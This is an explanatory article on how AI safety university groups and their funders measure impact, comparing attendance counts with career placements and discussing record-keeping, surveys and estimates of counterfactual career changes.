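# How AI safety university groups measure their impact: career outcomes versus attendance

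## What the groups are for, and what their funders ask them to count

AI safety university groups are student-run clubs for people interested in the risks from advanced AI, including the risk that humans lose control of it. They teach newcomers the main arguments and research problems, and help some members get jobs in the field. There were about 70 groups in 2024, up from almost none a few years earlier, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide from that year that pools the opinions of organizers at 13 groups. Many began within effective altruism (EA) groups and later separated from them. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

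Organizers and funders can judge such a group by counting the people who attend or the people whose careers change. A group can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What a group does

Most groups build their term around an introductory course, a weekly reading and discussion programme that organizers often call a fellowship. The 2024 guide, written by organizers, tentatively recommends a length of about seven weeks. Groups also put on talks, socials and reading groups. Some offer technical training or run their own research projects, with mixed results at best. Organizers therefore tend to refer keen members to outside programmes such as SPAR and MATS, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers.

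Each activity is supposed to lead to the next. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, by a former Oxford organizer, describes how talks and socials attracted people, those who were interested moved on to reading groups and labs, and the group then tried to speed up their careers. Kairos, the nonprofit that now funds most of these groups, lists opportunities for members in a similar order, starting with content, then a course, skills, something like an internship, and a full-time role.

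The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) has published figures for most of this chain. In the 2025–26 academic year, it drew about 360 applications for its introductory courses and accepted roughly 170. Its spring talks had a median of about 45 people in the room and 10 online. It counted 50 to 100 active members, and more than 15 members went into paid fellowships or full-time roles. The organizers give much of the credit to one-to-one conversations, and they hold about four a week with new people. One student met an organizer at a dinner and was helping to run the group within about a week. The student went on to the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

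### Who pays for them

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism (EA) groups worldwide, paid organizers at some leading universities until 2022. It ended the programme after trying to serve too many kinds of group at once, and referred organizers who wanted funding to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's new University Group Organizer Fellowship also covered groups focused on AI safety, forecasting or rationality. Bergal and Zabel, the two staff members who announced the fellowship that August, hoped these groups would reach students with different interests and motives from the usual EA recruit.

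For a while, AI safety groups got money and advice from different organizations. According to CEA's *Launch and grow your university group*, CEA spent a year piloting mentorship for AI safety organizers and turned the pilot into the Fieldbuilder Support Program in 2024. That autumn, CEA spun the programme off to the newly founded Kairos. Late in the same year, Open Philanthropy handed the funding of EA groups back to CEA. It kept funding AI safety groups but stopped paying their undergraduate organizers.

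In summer 2025, Open Philanthropy also stopped funding most of the AI safety groups. It said that organizers do better with more active support, which Kairos was better placed to give. Kairos combined funding and mentoring in its Pathfinder Fellowship. Under the terms Kairos announced, a group initially gets $500, then further funding based on a budget that its organizers draft with their mentors.

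In September 2026, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving over two years. The money covers all of Kairos's work, including SPAR, a workshop series and a planned incubator, so it isn't all for student clubs. Still, Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and Kairos is hiring a dedicated groups team.

### Four things to count

Ines, an imaginary student, arrives at university already intending to apply for a paid summer fellowship in AI safety. She goes to two of the group's talks in September and six sessions of its introductory course, the last in November. Over the winter she spends well over 100 hours reading and coding on her own. She applies for the fellowship, gets it and starts in June.

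The table shows how much the group has achieved with Ines according to each measure. It uses the definition of a regular attendee from the census of EA groups that CEA ran in December 2022 (CEA, 2023).

| Measure | What it counts | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance, with repeat visits | Every person at every event or session | 8 |
| Attendance, unique people | Each person once | 1 |
| Regular attendance | People who come at least once every two months | 0 |
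| Engaged members | People past a stated threshold of sustained involvement and action | 1 |
| Placements | Paid fellowships or jobs in AI safety, whatever caused them | 1 |
| Counterfactual career changes | Moves into AI safety work that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the group | 0 |

The zero in the last row depends on a guess about what Ines would have done without the group. If an organizer's advice on her application got her the fellowship a year sooner, she also counts in that row, as an acceleration.

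Whether she counts as an engaged member depends on where the group sets the threshold. CEA's census used an exact one for an "engaged EA", who had to meet all of these conditions:

- 100 hours or more spent engaging with EA content, such as course readings, talks, podcasts or videos.
- At least one action in which EA ideas and principles played a major role: taking the Giving What We Can pledge (a promise to donate a share of one's income), applying for specific internships or jobs, choosing a degree programme, or volunteering six or more hours a week on EA-related projects.
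- At least two points of contact with the group in the past year, meaning an event or a one-to-one with an organizer.

The hours requirement is demanding, since completing a seven-week course at five hours a week gives a student 35 hours, about a third of the total needed. The action requirement is easier to meet because applying for a job counts, even if the student doesn't get it.

CEA warned readers of the census not to confuse this label with another it used, the highly engaged EA (HEA). In 2021 CEA described HEAs as people who are motivated in part by an impartial care for others, think very carefully about how best to help, and take significant actions to do so, most likely through their careers. The description did not specify a number of hours. CEA set "quite a high bar" for each attribute and checked whether people met it by interviewing them or finding other strong evidence, such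 as a job at a demanding organization with close ties to the movement.

Small changes in wording can change these counts a lot. CEA has also defined an engaged EA more loosely, as someone who takes significant actions motivated by EA principles. A commenter on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention* pointed out that more than half of respondents to the movement's general survey would meet that definition, whereas only about 10% worked for EA organizations or held community-building grants.

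AI safety groups set their own thresholds for membership. MAIA, the group at MIT, expects applicants to have finished an introductory course or have equivalent experience, and its board decides case by case. According to the 2024 guide, some groups admit nearly every course graduate who applies, while others are more selective. So two groups that each report 60 members may have applied quite different standards.

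### What the funders have put in writing

The clearest early statement of the groups' purpose comes from Bergal, who was writing about everyone the 2022 fellowship might fund, including both kinds of group. She said that groups would generally do better with "a small core membership with lots of high-quality object-level discussions" than by putting most of their attention into attracting more people. (Object-level discussions are about the subject itself rather than the community or its strategy.) She still thought outreach deserved substantial time, especially at the start of the year.

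Open Philanthropy judged the organizers instead of turning this preference into a number. Zabel conceded that the outputs of group organizing are often relatively hard to measure, and that the team had limited capacity for vetting. Bergal looked for organizers who were truth-seeking, understood their subject and were not off-putting, and by the time of the announcement the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 it had evaluated directly. The case for funding the groups at all did rest on careers, because in an earlier survey people in jobs that Open Philanthropy valued had given student groups part of the credit.

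CEA has published actual targets, and they apply to EA groups only. In October 2024 CEA said it wanted at least ten groups at top universities to be operating at an exceptional level by June 2027. Each group would work towards:

- 8 or more new highly engaged people per academic year, taking significant actions motivated by EA principles
- 50 or more students completing introductory courses
- 15 to 20 members attending EA conferences
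- a documented handover process for new leaders

CEA described these four measures as its current thinking and asked organizers not to pursue them naively. Two of the four are participation figures, so even a funder that cares most about what people go on to do still wants to know how many finished the course. In February 2026, CEA reported that the number of highly engaged members at its pilot groups had risen from 36 in 2024 to 84 in 2025. It also tracks how many recent alumni of its programmes go on to significant, impactful action, which it treats as a slower indicator.

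Less documentation is available for AI safety groups. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* page gives the aim as preparing organizers "and their group members for careers in the field", and sets no numerical target. Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* is the form for experienced organizers who want money without mentoring. Applicants state their goals for the semester, select the activities they plan, request an amount and upload a budget. The form does not ask how many members the group has placed, how many it has gained or what each one cost. It does ask for consent to share data with organizations that are recruiting or that research how groups are funded, and applicants can refuse without hurting their chances.

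None of these pages or the funding announcements contains a rule that AI safety groups must report cost per engaged member. If funders apply that standard, it is informal, or organizers have inferred it from what funders praise. Kairos may well collect more data privately. It surveys participants before and after its programmes, and it has searched for former participants itself to count how many now work in the field. It found about 80 in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations, counting participants from all its programmes, not just the student groups.

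### The case for counting heads, and its limits

Attendance is a useful measure because it is easy to collect and available quickly. An organizer needs only a sign-in sheet and has the count the same night. If sign-ups halve after a group loses access to a department's mailing list, the organizers know within days that they have an outreach problem and roughly where it is. CEA had no career outcomes to report a few months into its pilot, so the early results it shared in October 2024 were that almost every group had 20 or more course sign-ups and that organizers were satisfied.

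Career outcomes come late and in small numbers. Suppose a group places three people in an average year and the placements are independent of one another. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the group will place one person or nobody in about a fifth of years, and five or more in nearly another fifth, even if its quality never changes. A committee that changes its programme after one bad year is probably reacting to noise, but most of its members will have graduated by the time the group has a few years of data. It is even harder to establish whether the group caused a placement. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, written by the founders of the University of British Columbia group, reports that about 50 people took part in the group's programmes in the first year, and that within two years at least four people were working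 on AI safety because of it. The participation figure is a matter of record, but crediting the group with those four careers requires a judgement about what the four people would otherwise have done.

Organizers can learn very little from attendance about the results they want. In CEA's census, the median EA group drew no more people in 2022 than in 2020, yet the median number of engaged EAs per group rose from 2 to 6. The engagement figures are organizers' estimates, and only 57% of groups supplied one for 2022, so the size of the rise is doubtful, but attendance alone would have shown no growth. Georgia Tech's group had the opposite problem with its intensive technical training. About 40 people enrolled, but only two still work with the group, and the organizers have dropped the format.

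Head counts are also less reliable than they look. One EA group told CEA it had held 210 events in six months, but the total would have been 80 if it hadn't counted every weekly meeting of every course cohort separately. A single event with 500 people can draw more attendees than a year of small meetings, which is partly why the top tenth of groups in the census accounted for almost half of all attendees.

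The strongest reason to distrust attendance as a goal, though, is that good practice often lowers it. Organizers at a 2024 workshop voted nine to two in favour of accepting fewer than half of the applicants to introductory courses. A group funded according to attendance would have a financial reason to accept more of them, and to spend an hour putting up posters for a pizza night rather than talking to one promising student. Yet Building Capacity's *The Three Pillars* argues that a small number of course participants will account for most of the later impact. If that is right, the hour with the student is usually the better use of time.

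Breadth still has value, because organizers can't reliably pick those few people in advance. Georgia Tech's group turned away several great applicants in the autumn for lack of places, and it now advises other groups to run more courses if they have the applicants to fill them. Organizers can sensibly use attendance during a term to check whether enough of the right students are turning up, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a group deserves its funding.

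Funders may now get the better evidence sooner. When Kairos started in 2024, it guessed that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, so some results would come in before the organizers responsible for them have left. However, the estimate applies only to the people Kairos rates most highly, roughly the top 30% for Pathfinder.

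## Recording members' progress from first event to job

A group that wants to show it influenced members' careers has to start keeping records long before anyone gets a job. By the time a former member joins a safety organization, no one is likely to remember how interested they were in their first week, and their university email address may have stopped working. The procedure is simple. Organizers set goals that an outsider could check, define the stages from first event to job and the evidence for each, ask every newcomer a few questions, get permission to keep the answers, and look people up again later. Most groups that have published figures skipped at least one of these steps.

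### Goals that someone can check

The founders of the University of British Columbia (UBC) group wrote down their goals before its first year, 2024–25. They wanted to get one to three students "really excited" about AI safety, to hold high-quality conversations every week, and to have four or more people working on AI safety within two years because of the group. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they admit that these goals were too vague to measure, and ask what "really excited", "high-quality" and "working on AI safety" were supposed to mean.

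Interest was much higher than the founders expected. In the first term, 58 people applied for the introductory course and the group accepted 32. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in the field. The goal of four may still not have been met, because it counts only people who work in the field because of the group. Josh, one of the two founders, guesses that the group helped cause at least some of these career decisions, which could mean two people or six.

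A better goal would be "By September 2026, at least four people who first came to the group in 2024–25 will have started a paid AI safety job or fellowship lasting three months or more." Two strangers with the same list of names, jobs and qualifying employers would agree on whether the group had met this goal. The group would still need to assess separately whether it caused those outcomes.

### Stages, and a baseline for each person

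A usable record for Ines, the imaginary student who arrived already planning to apply for a fellowship, might look like this. The threshold for an engaged member comes from CEA's census, and the other thresholds are only examples.

| Stage | Evidence | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Form at the first session: year of study, career plans, earlier programmes, intention to work in AI safety from 1 to 5 | September: plans to apply for a fellowship; 5 |
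| Course graduate | At least five of seven sessions | November: six sessions |
| Engaged member | 100 hours, one significant action, two contacts with the group in a year | By spring: hours logged, application sent |
| Placement | Offer or public profile, with employer, role and start date | June: paid fellowship |
| Follow-up | Reply to a message, or public profile | Due the following September |

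The entry form is the most useful part. Without it, it looks as if the course turned Ines from a student into a safety researcher. UBC had a real case like this. At a dance class, Lucy, the other founder, got talking about AI with someone who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. CEA found the same problem on a larger scale when it counted recent programme participants in high-impact jobs. About 30% of the growth in that count in 2025 came from professionals who already had such jobs when they first engaged with CEA.

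Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published figures for more stages than most groups have. In 2025–26, its policy cohorts ended at about 85% of their starting size and its technical cohorts at about 50%. If everyone it accepted started, roughly 100 people remained at the end.

To measure its conversion rate, the group would have to follow everyone who started in 2025–26 and count how many later find jobs. Dividing that year's 15 or more placements by the roughly 170 people accepted gives about one in ten, but this isn't a conversion rate because the people who got jobs that year didn't necessarily take the course that year. Parv, the student now at METR, was already an organizer in 2024–25.

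It also matters which group a percentage is calculated from. Yixiong and Parv estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that more than 90% of Georgia Tech's organizers and engaged members had taken the introductory course, while fewer than 20% of course participants became engaged members. Quoting only the first figure will make the course seem far more effective than it is.

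They also reported that eight people had joined the group's new intensive technical training, and that most of them planned to become full-time safety researchers. Stated plans don't deserve much weight, since only two of the 40 or so eventual participants still work with the group. But staying with the group is a poor measure of success, because the other 38 or so would include anyone who left for a research job. A group should therefore record whether people are still in the field, wherever they work.

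Georgia Tech's organizers also say that almost everyone who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed early interest in AI safety. They take this as a reason to invest heavily in a few promising people. That may be right, but they don't say how many people showed early interest and then drifted away. Early interest would be a strong predictor of success if 14 of 20 people who showed it got jobs, but a weak one if only 14 of 100 did.

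The organizers also give promising members more one-to-one conversations, referrals and trips, which may cause some of the pattern. Or the group may mostly be finding people who were heading for the field anyway. Asking everyone the same question when they join would at least show how many were already keen.

### Before-and-after surveys

UBC has published data on participants' career intentions, which most groups have not. After the first and seventh sessions of its technical course, participants anonymously rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The mean was 3.41 from 22 replies after session 1 and 3.69 from 16 replies after session 7. The data cover the first term only, because Josh forgot to run the survey in the second.

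A rise of 0.28 points could easily be chance. The founders did not publish how widely the answers varied, so the calculation needs an assumption: a standard deviation of 1.1, which is plausible for a five-point scale. Treating the two rounds as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

1.1 × √(1/22 + 1/16) ≈ 0.36

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.0. In other words, the replies are compatible with a small fall in interest, no change at all, or a rise of a whole point.

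Dropout could also produce the rise without anyone changing their mind. The 22 early replies add up to 75 points and the 16 later ones to 59. Suppose the 16 later respondents had also replied the first time and given the same answers, and the other six had dropped out. Those six would have scored a total of 16 points at the start, an average of 2.7. This is a second assumption, and nobody can check it because the replies were anonymous.

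The median was 3.5 both times, which on a scale of whole numbers means that exactly half of the replies were a 4 or a 5 (11 of 22, then 8 of 16). So the share of respondents who intended to pursue such a career did not change. This also makes dropout alone a bit less plausible as an explanation, because three of the six people who left would have had to agree with the statement while the other three disagreed, mostly strongly. A mixture of dropout and small changes of mind seems more likely. Josh thinks a modest effect is possible and a big one unlikely, and as a facilitator he didn't get the impression that people were changing their plans.

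If organizers match each participant's first and second answers, the average won't rise just because some people dropped out. Each participant writes the same private code on both forms, such as the last two digits of a phone number and the first letter of a childhood street. The organizers then compare each person's two answers and leave out anyone who answered only once.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because people who start out keen tend to stay keen. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.7 (again an assumption), the standard deviation of the change is 1.1 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 0.85. With 16 pairs and the same rise of 0.28, the 95% interval narrows to about −0.1 to +0.7.

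That range still includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.28, a group would need about 73 matched pairs of replies, or about 240 replies in each round if it couldn't match them. A group of UBC's size would need several terms to collect even the 73 pairs, and they would describe only the people who stayed.

Members' actions are often more informative, and an organizer can count them without a survey. UBC twice invited course participants to try a short project. Nobody completed one the first time, and two people showed up the second. Only one first-term participant wanted to facilitate the next term. Josh blames some of the poor turnout on timing, since the second attempt fell in the week before finals, but these numbers fit his view that interest wasn't leading to much action. The group's successors plan to build a project, such as a blog post or a replication of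 a paper, into each course. The projects would teach students something and give the group a clearer test of who has moved to the next stage.

### Comparing one year with another

Comparing years is hard even when every stage is recorded, as CEA's pilot programme for EA groups at top universities shows. The counts below are CEA's, and the growth rates and shares are recalculated from them.

| Pilot groups | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share of attendees, 2024 | Share of attendees, 2025 |
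|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory event attendees | 205 | 638 | 211% | 100% | 100% |
| Course graduates | 113 | 235 | 108% | 55% | 37% |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | 133% | 18% | 13% |

CEA reported growth of 209% for course graduates and 233% for highly engaged members, but those figures are roughly the 2025 counts as percentages of the 2024 counts, not the increases. A group that goes from 36 members to 84 has grown by 133%, although 84 is 233% of 36.

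Attendance grew fastest, so the ratio of highly engaged members to attendees fell from about 18% to 13%. The whole fall came between the introductory event and the end of the course. The ratio of highly engaged members to course graduates rose from 32% to 36%. The groups may have attracted more casual visitors, who left early without harming the later stages. But as at Georgia Tech, these are yearly totals. Many of the 84 may have gone to their first event in 2024 or earlier, and dividing this year's engaged members by this year's newcomers makes a fast-growing group look worse.

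The two years probably don't cover the same groups either. CEA says it increased the number of groups it supports through the pilot, but it doesn't give results for each group. Zach and Oscar (2026) write in *Building sustainable momentum* that CEA also revived several groups at pilot universities, including Stanford's. Growth from new or revived groups is real, but it isn't evidence that existing groups got better at helping members progress.

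The 2024 baseline also looks unreliable. CEA launched the pilot with ten groups in July 2024. After the autumn term, CEA reported that applications for introductory courses averaged 32 per group, up from 14 a year earlier, and said it lacked full baseline data. If all ten groups are in that average, they received about 320 applications in one term. Yet CEA later counted only 205 people at their introductory events in all of 2024.

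Many students may have applied without going to an event, or the attendance count may have been incomplete. With 320 people as the starting point, the 36 highly engaged members would be 11%, and conversion would have risen in 2025 instead of falling. CEA can't easily settle the matter because it doesn't systematically collect names at these events and relies on educated guesses to remove duplicates. It could still publish the figures for only the groups that took part in both years.

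### Who counts, and which jobs

A record of members' progress that left out organizers, who are members too, would miss one of the main things a group does. According to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a post of advice for organizers, the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. UBC's founders describe organizing as their way into the field, and Lucy did a full-time AI safety fellowship in London during the group's second term.

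Including organizers without saying so is worse, because readers will assume that the courses produced those careers. Founders in particular cared about AI safety before there was a group to join. Organizing can also hold people back. One commenter on the advice post regretted much of the time spent starting a club in college, because it left less time to build skills for direct work. The sensible rule is to count organizers on a separate line and note whether each joined as an ordinary participant or was already committed. Someone who took the course, became an organizer and then got a job is good evidence for the group's programmes, unlike a founder who got the same job.

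Groups also need a rule for which jobs count as working in AI safety. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined more than 600 profiles of alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined this, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His estimate may be roughly right, but nobody can check it by repeating the count. He also found that 139 of 647 alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so a group that counts positions instead of people will count some of its successes twice.

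The most contested jobs are at the companies building the most advanced AI. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, around 30 people, worked at these companies outside the safety teams. A commenter said the breakdown by company and role was critical because people in those non-safety jobs may be adding to the risk.

Some people also doubt that safety jobs are a good outcome. When Kairos announced its new funding, a commenter asked how it would avoid training people who help AI companies move faster, since better safety work can allow faster progress on AI's abilities. A university organizer replied that so few people work on safety that training one safety researcher is probably worth it even if it also means training one capabilities researcher, someone who makes AI more powerful. The commenter was not persuaded. If AI progress needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher,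 and high salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities work, then training one of each might speed up progress by supplying the safety researcher the companies lacked.

Critics also argue that employees have little influence over a company's safety decisions and become less free to criticize it. But some people with long experience in the field have decided to take these jobs. Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, has published his thinking about Anthropic and about safety-focused people working at AI companies.

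A student group can record each member's employer, team and role without settling this argument, and report safety jobs at AI companies separately from safety jobs elsewhere. A job at an AI company that is unrelated to safety shouldn't count as a placement, but the group should still record it, because a funder would want to know if a fifth of the members took such jobs.

The rest can be varied, as on Georgia Tech's list, which includes Meta's alignment team, METR, the Georgia House of Representatives, the American Enterprise Institute (a think tank) and many projects at SPAR. A job in a state legislature belongs in the count if the person works on AI policy there, which you can't tell from the employer's name alone.

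### Following people up

It is easiest to ask for permission at the start. The entry form can ask for a personal email address and for consent to keep the answers, contact the person later and check public profiles. It should say who will see the information, and the group should let people take the course even if they refuse.

The best time to contact members depends on how long career changes take, and estimates differ a lot. Kairos now expects five to nine months, but only for its most promising participants, who are roughly the top 10% in SPAR. Kairos has seen more people make risky moves, such as leaving university to work on AI safety.

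Even for them, the new figure may be too low, because an average over recent participants who have already succeeded leaves out those who will take longer. Someone who joined nine months ago, for example, can't yet have taken two years. Kairos doesn't explain how it handled this.

Younger students take longer to get from a first event to a job. Yixiong and Parv thought that a good first-year undergraduate would need at least two years to gain enough technical skill for a job in industry, whereas most graduate students could simply refocus their research. Replying to them, an organizer at the University of Chicago estimated that a very junior student would take more than three years to reach a good research organization. A group's mix of students therefore affects how soon its members can reach jobs. Of the roughly 170 people Georgia Tech's group accepted in 2025–26, 70 were undergraduates,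 72 were graduate students and 27 weren't students.

A reasonable schedule would be to check on members after nine months and then once a year until at least the third year. Groups should count from when someone joins, not when they graduate, because some of the members who enter the field fastest never graduate. The Chicago organizer knew of three students who had dropped out to work on AI safety sooner.

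Public profiles help, but they are incomplete. Clay could find only alumni who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. CEA also relied on LinkedIn data, and when its supplier had a problem in November 2025, CEA had to extrapolate the rest of the year. A short message will reach some people a search misses. If someone doesn't reply and has no profile, the accurate entry is "unknown".

Kairos is trying to make this easier with Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have taken part in AI safety programmes or applied for jobs. Bryan Sukidi, who has been building it, explains in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* that organizations now share this information through referrals, one-off requests and messy spreadsheets. They contribute data to Talent Commons with people's consent, and organizers and hiring managers can search all of it. The early pilot involves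 MATS, Kairos's own programmes and Constellation, which runs a residency with Kairos for AI safety generalists (people whose work includes recruiting and running events). Candidates can see everything in their profiles, add to it, or opt out at any time.

The database is mainly for recruitment, but Kairos also hopes that people will use it to track the impact of programmes. That could save a student group a lot of searching, since it might learn that a former member joined MATS two years after taking the course without having to find them. The database would be less useful for learning about members who left the field. They have little reason to update a profile meant mainly for employers, so the group would still need to write to them itself.

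## Estimating how many career changes the group caused

Ines counts as a placement but not as a career change, because she would probably have got her fellowship without the group. This is a guess, and every count of career changes depends on similar guesses.

A group's placements usually outnumber the career changes it caused. Some members, like Ines, were already heading for the field when they joined. Most of those who get jobs have also been through other programmes. Others would have reached the same job a year or two later without the group, so it gets credit only for the extra year or two of work.

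CEA supported student groups for years without establishing how many career changes they caused. In a public exchange about whether CEA should run more experiments, a member of its groups team wrote that it had a reasonable but incomplete idea of how many people the groups drew in, and was "unsure how many of those people would have become engaged in EA anyway".

### Asking people what helped them

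The simplest method is to ask people with good careers how they got there. Open Philanthropy did this in autumn 2020 and later used the answers to help make the case for funding student organizers. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation, mostly to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers expected to do unusually valuable work on the long-term future. It had 217 respondents. The results are now dated, since most of the influences people reported probably occurred between 2015 and 2018, before nearly all of today's AI safety groups existed. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but only a few were single-topic groups, such as an AI safety reading group.

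Respondents rated how much 34 organizations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into "impact points". Each got 1 point if it slightly helped someone, 3 if it helped, and 10 if it helped a lot. Each person could answer "helped a lot" only three times. Hindering ratings subtracted the same amounts. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", Open Philanthropy used the average, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1. In a weighted version, it multiplied each person's points by its own rough guess at how much good their career would do.

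Of the respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group. Open Philanthropy found that university groups received 64% of the points that went to groups, or 76% with the weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% weighted, though they had been running longer than many of the others. Bergal and Zabel estimated that groups of every kind received only 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA and related sources. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or about 4–5% of the total.

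These percentages can't be converted into a number of careers because shares of credit always add up to 100%. Respondents could have given student groups the same 4–5% whether the groups had changed forty careers or none. They also answered a separate question about whether something else would have had a similar effect, but the impact points don't include those answers.

The ranking of local groups also depended on how the question was worded. They came first or tied for first in the weighted results when respondents described in their own words what had helped them, but fourth or seventh when respondents rated or picked from the list. Rose checked 50 replies closely and found that about a fifth of those people named one influence as a top factor and later ranked a different one above it. Rose suspects that some people who are asked whether an organization helped them instead answer whether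 they like it.

The choice of respondents is a more serious problem for estimating a group's effect. Nearly all of them had succeeded, so their answers reveal little about people who drifted away from a group or were put off by one. A fair number had also founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that running the group drew them further in, which is a real effect, but not one that a first-year student gets from attending the course.

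Alumni surveys are prone to response bias. MATS (2026) received 123 replies to a survey of its former fellows. It warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to answer, and that their views on what MATS caused are subjective. The replies are more useful for learning how the programme helped: 32 people credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections. A student group could use similar answers to decide which activities to keep.

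### Putting a probability on each person

Impact Academy, which ran a training programme called Future Academy, tried to put a number on its own contribution. According to Schmidt, in *Description of primary metric*, staff score each participant's expected career contribution before and after the programme, then multiply the change by the share of it they think the programme caused:

(score after − score before) × share caused

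The possible scores are 0, 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 and 1,000, with negative scores for careers that look harmful. A person at 2 could probably do junior work on an important problem within a year, but might not want to or might not excel at it. A person at 10 has usually taken a significant step, such as a junior job, and has made a convincing case that they could go much further. In Schmidt's example, an imaginary participant, Alice, goes from 2 to 10, and she and the staff attribute 10% of the change to the programme, which gives (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8.

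Staff choose the share from four values, which are 0, 0.1 ("somewhat"), 0.5 ("substantially") and 1 ("completely"). Alice's result is 0.8 if they decide her change was somewhat due to the programme, 4 if substantially and 8 if completely, although her career is the same in each case. The University of British Columbia group's estimate also depends on the share chosen. It knows of about seven former participants in the field, so it caused 0.7 career changes if the share for each is 0.1, 3.5 if it is 0.5, and seven if it is 1.

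Organizers can easily credit their group with a share of 0.1 too often. Suppose 30 members like Ines all go from 2 to 10 and would have done so without the group. If the organizers put "somewhat" for each of them to be generous to themselves, the group scores 24, the same as if it had completely caused three of these career changes.

The scale's large steps add to the problem. If the staff had scored Alice 100 instead of 10, her result would have been 9.8, more than twelve times as high. The later score is also partly a forecast, because staff give it when the programme ends and Schmidt expects most of the impact to show only after a year or two.

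The guess still has some value. Any claim about career changes implicitly assumes how much of each change to credit to the group, and writing that share down for each person lets others dispute it. It would help if organizers also gave a low and a high figure, and a sentence on what the person would probably have done otherwise.

### Tracing what people did next

An outsider can check some of these guesses against what people did. The organizers of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers do a research project in a team, paid Arb Research $10,000 for such an evaluation. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three of the camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting work from the camp project. After excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they counted eight people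 who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

They also sent a survey to past participants. Of the 24 who replied, four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them the way they were already going. Depending on which figures you believe, the camp converted

- 21 of 101 people (21%), if everyone who began publishing did so because of the camp
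- 4 of 24 (17%), if the people who replied were typical
- 8 of 101 (8%), after the closer look at backgrounds
- 4 of 249 (1.6%), if it converted nobody who ignored the survey.

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. That reading seems sensible, but the highest figure for the same programme is 13 times the lowest. The filter for research experience could also err in both directions, by excluding an experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to work on safety or including a beginner who was about to start publishing anyway. Holton and Yagudin disclose that Arb's directors were former participants. Holton, who did the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody who owed their position to the camp, but found several clear cases.

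A commenter from MATS objected that conversion was the wrong thing to look for in a programme like MATS, which believes much of its effect comes from getting people up to speed sooner. BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses, has tried to count both effects. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the 342 people it accepted that year. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later it found 123 doing so roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

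BlueDot then checked those 105 people's applications. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. The other 85 had already wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot classes them as accelerated. The 20 make up about 6% of everyone accepted, close to the figure for AI Safety Camp. The headline could be misread as crediting the course with all 105 careers.

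BlueDot could make this split only because it had asked about career plans at the start. The split is still rough, because applicants have a reason to sound keen, and some of the 85 may have been less committed than they claimed. ChatGPT also came out in late 2022 and made many people take AI more seriously, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans without any course.

BlueDot also doesn't estimate how much sooner the 85 got there, and the value of the course depends heavily on that. Suppose each of the 20 does five years of safety work that would otherwise not have happened, for a total of 100 years. The 85 would match this if the course brought their careers forward by about 14 months each. If it saved them three months each, they would add only about 21 years.

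Kairos makes a stronger claim with less published evidence. It says it was the main influence on a very large fraction of about 80 former participants in full-time roles. An AI agent compiled the list of these participants, and staff checked each one by hand. Kairos gives three reasons for its claim: its programmes reach people early, many of the 80 had taken part in no other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after its programmes.

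The second reason is the strongest, because it limits how many other programmes could also have influenced the same people. But they might still have found one of those programmes without Kairos, or might already have been reading about AI safety for years. Early contact has a similar weakness, because Georgia Tech's organizers noticed early interest in nearly everyone who later did well. The surveys could provide better evidence, but Kairos hasn't published them or said how many of the 80 career changes it would claim. The count of 80 is probably sound, but the share that Kairos caused is still Kairos's own judgement, and Kairos has the most to gain from it.

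### Comparing participants with people who missed out

All of these methods rely on someone imagining what would have happened otherwise. A comparison group replaces some of that imagining with data. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organize an effective altruism conference in Australia in 2023, used one in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024). They surveyed attendees and non-attendees before the conference and six months after it, finding the non-attendees through the movement's Australian mailing list and online groups. Both surveys were completed by 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees.

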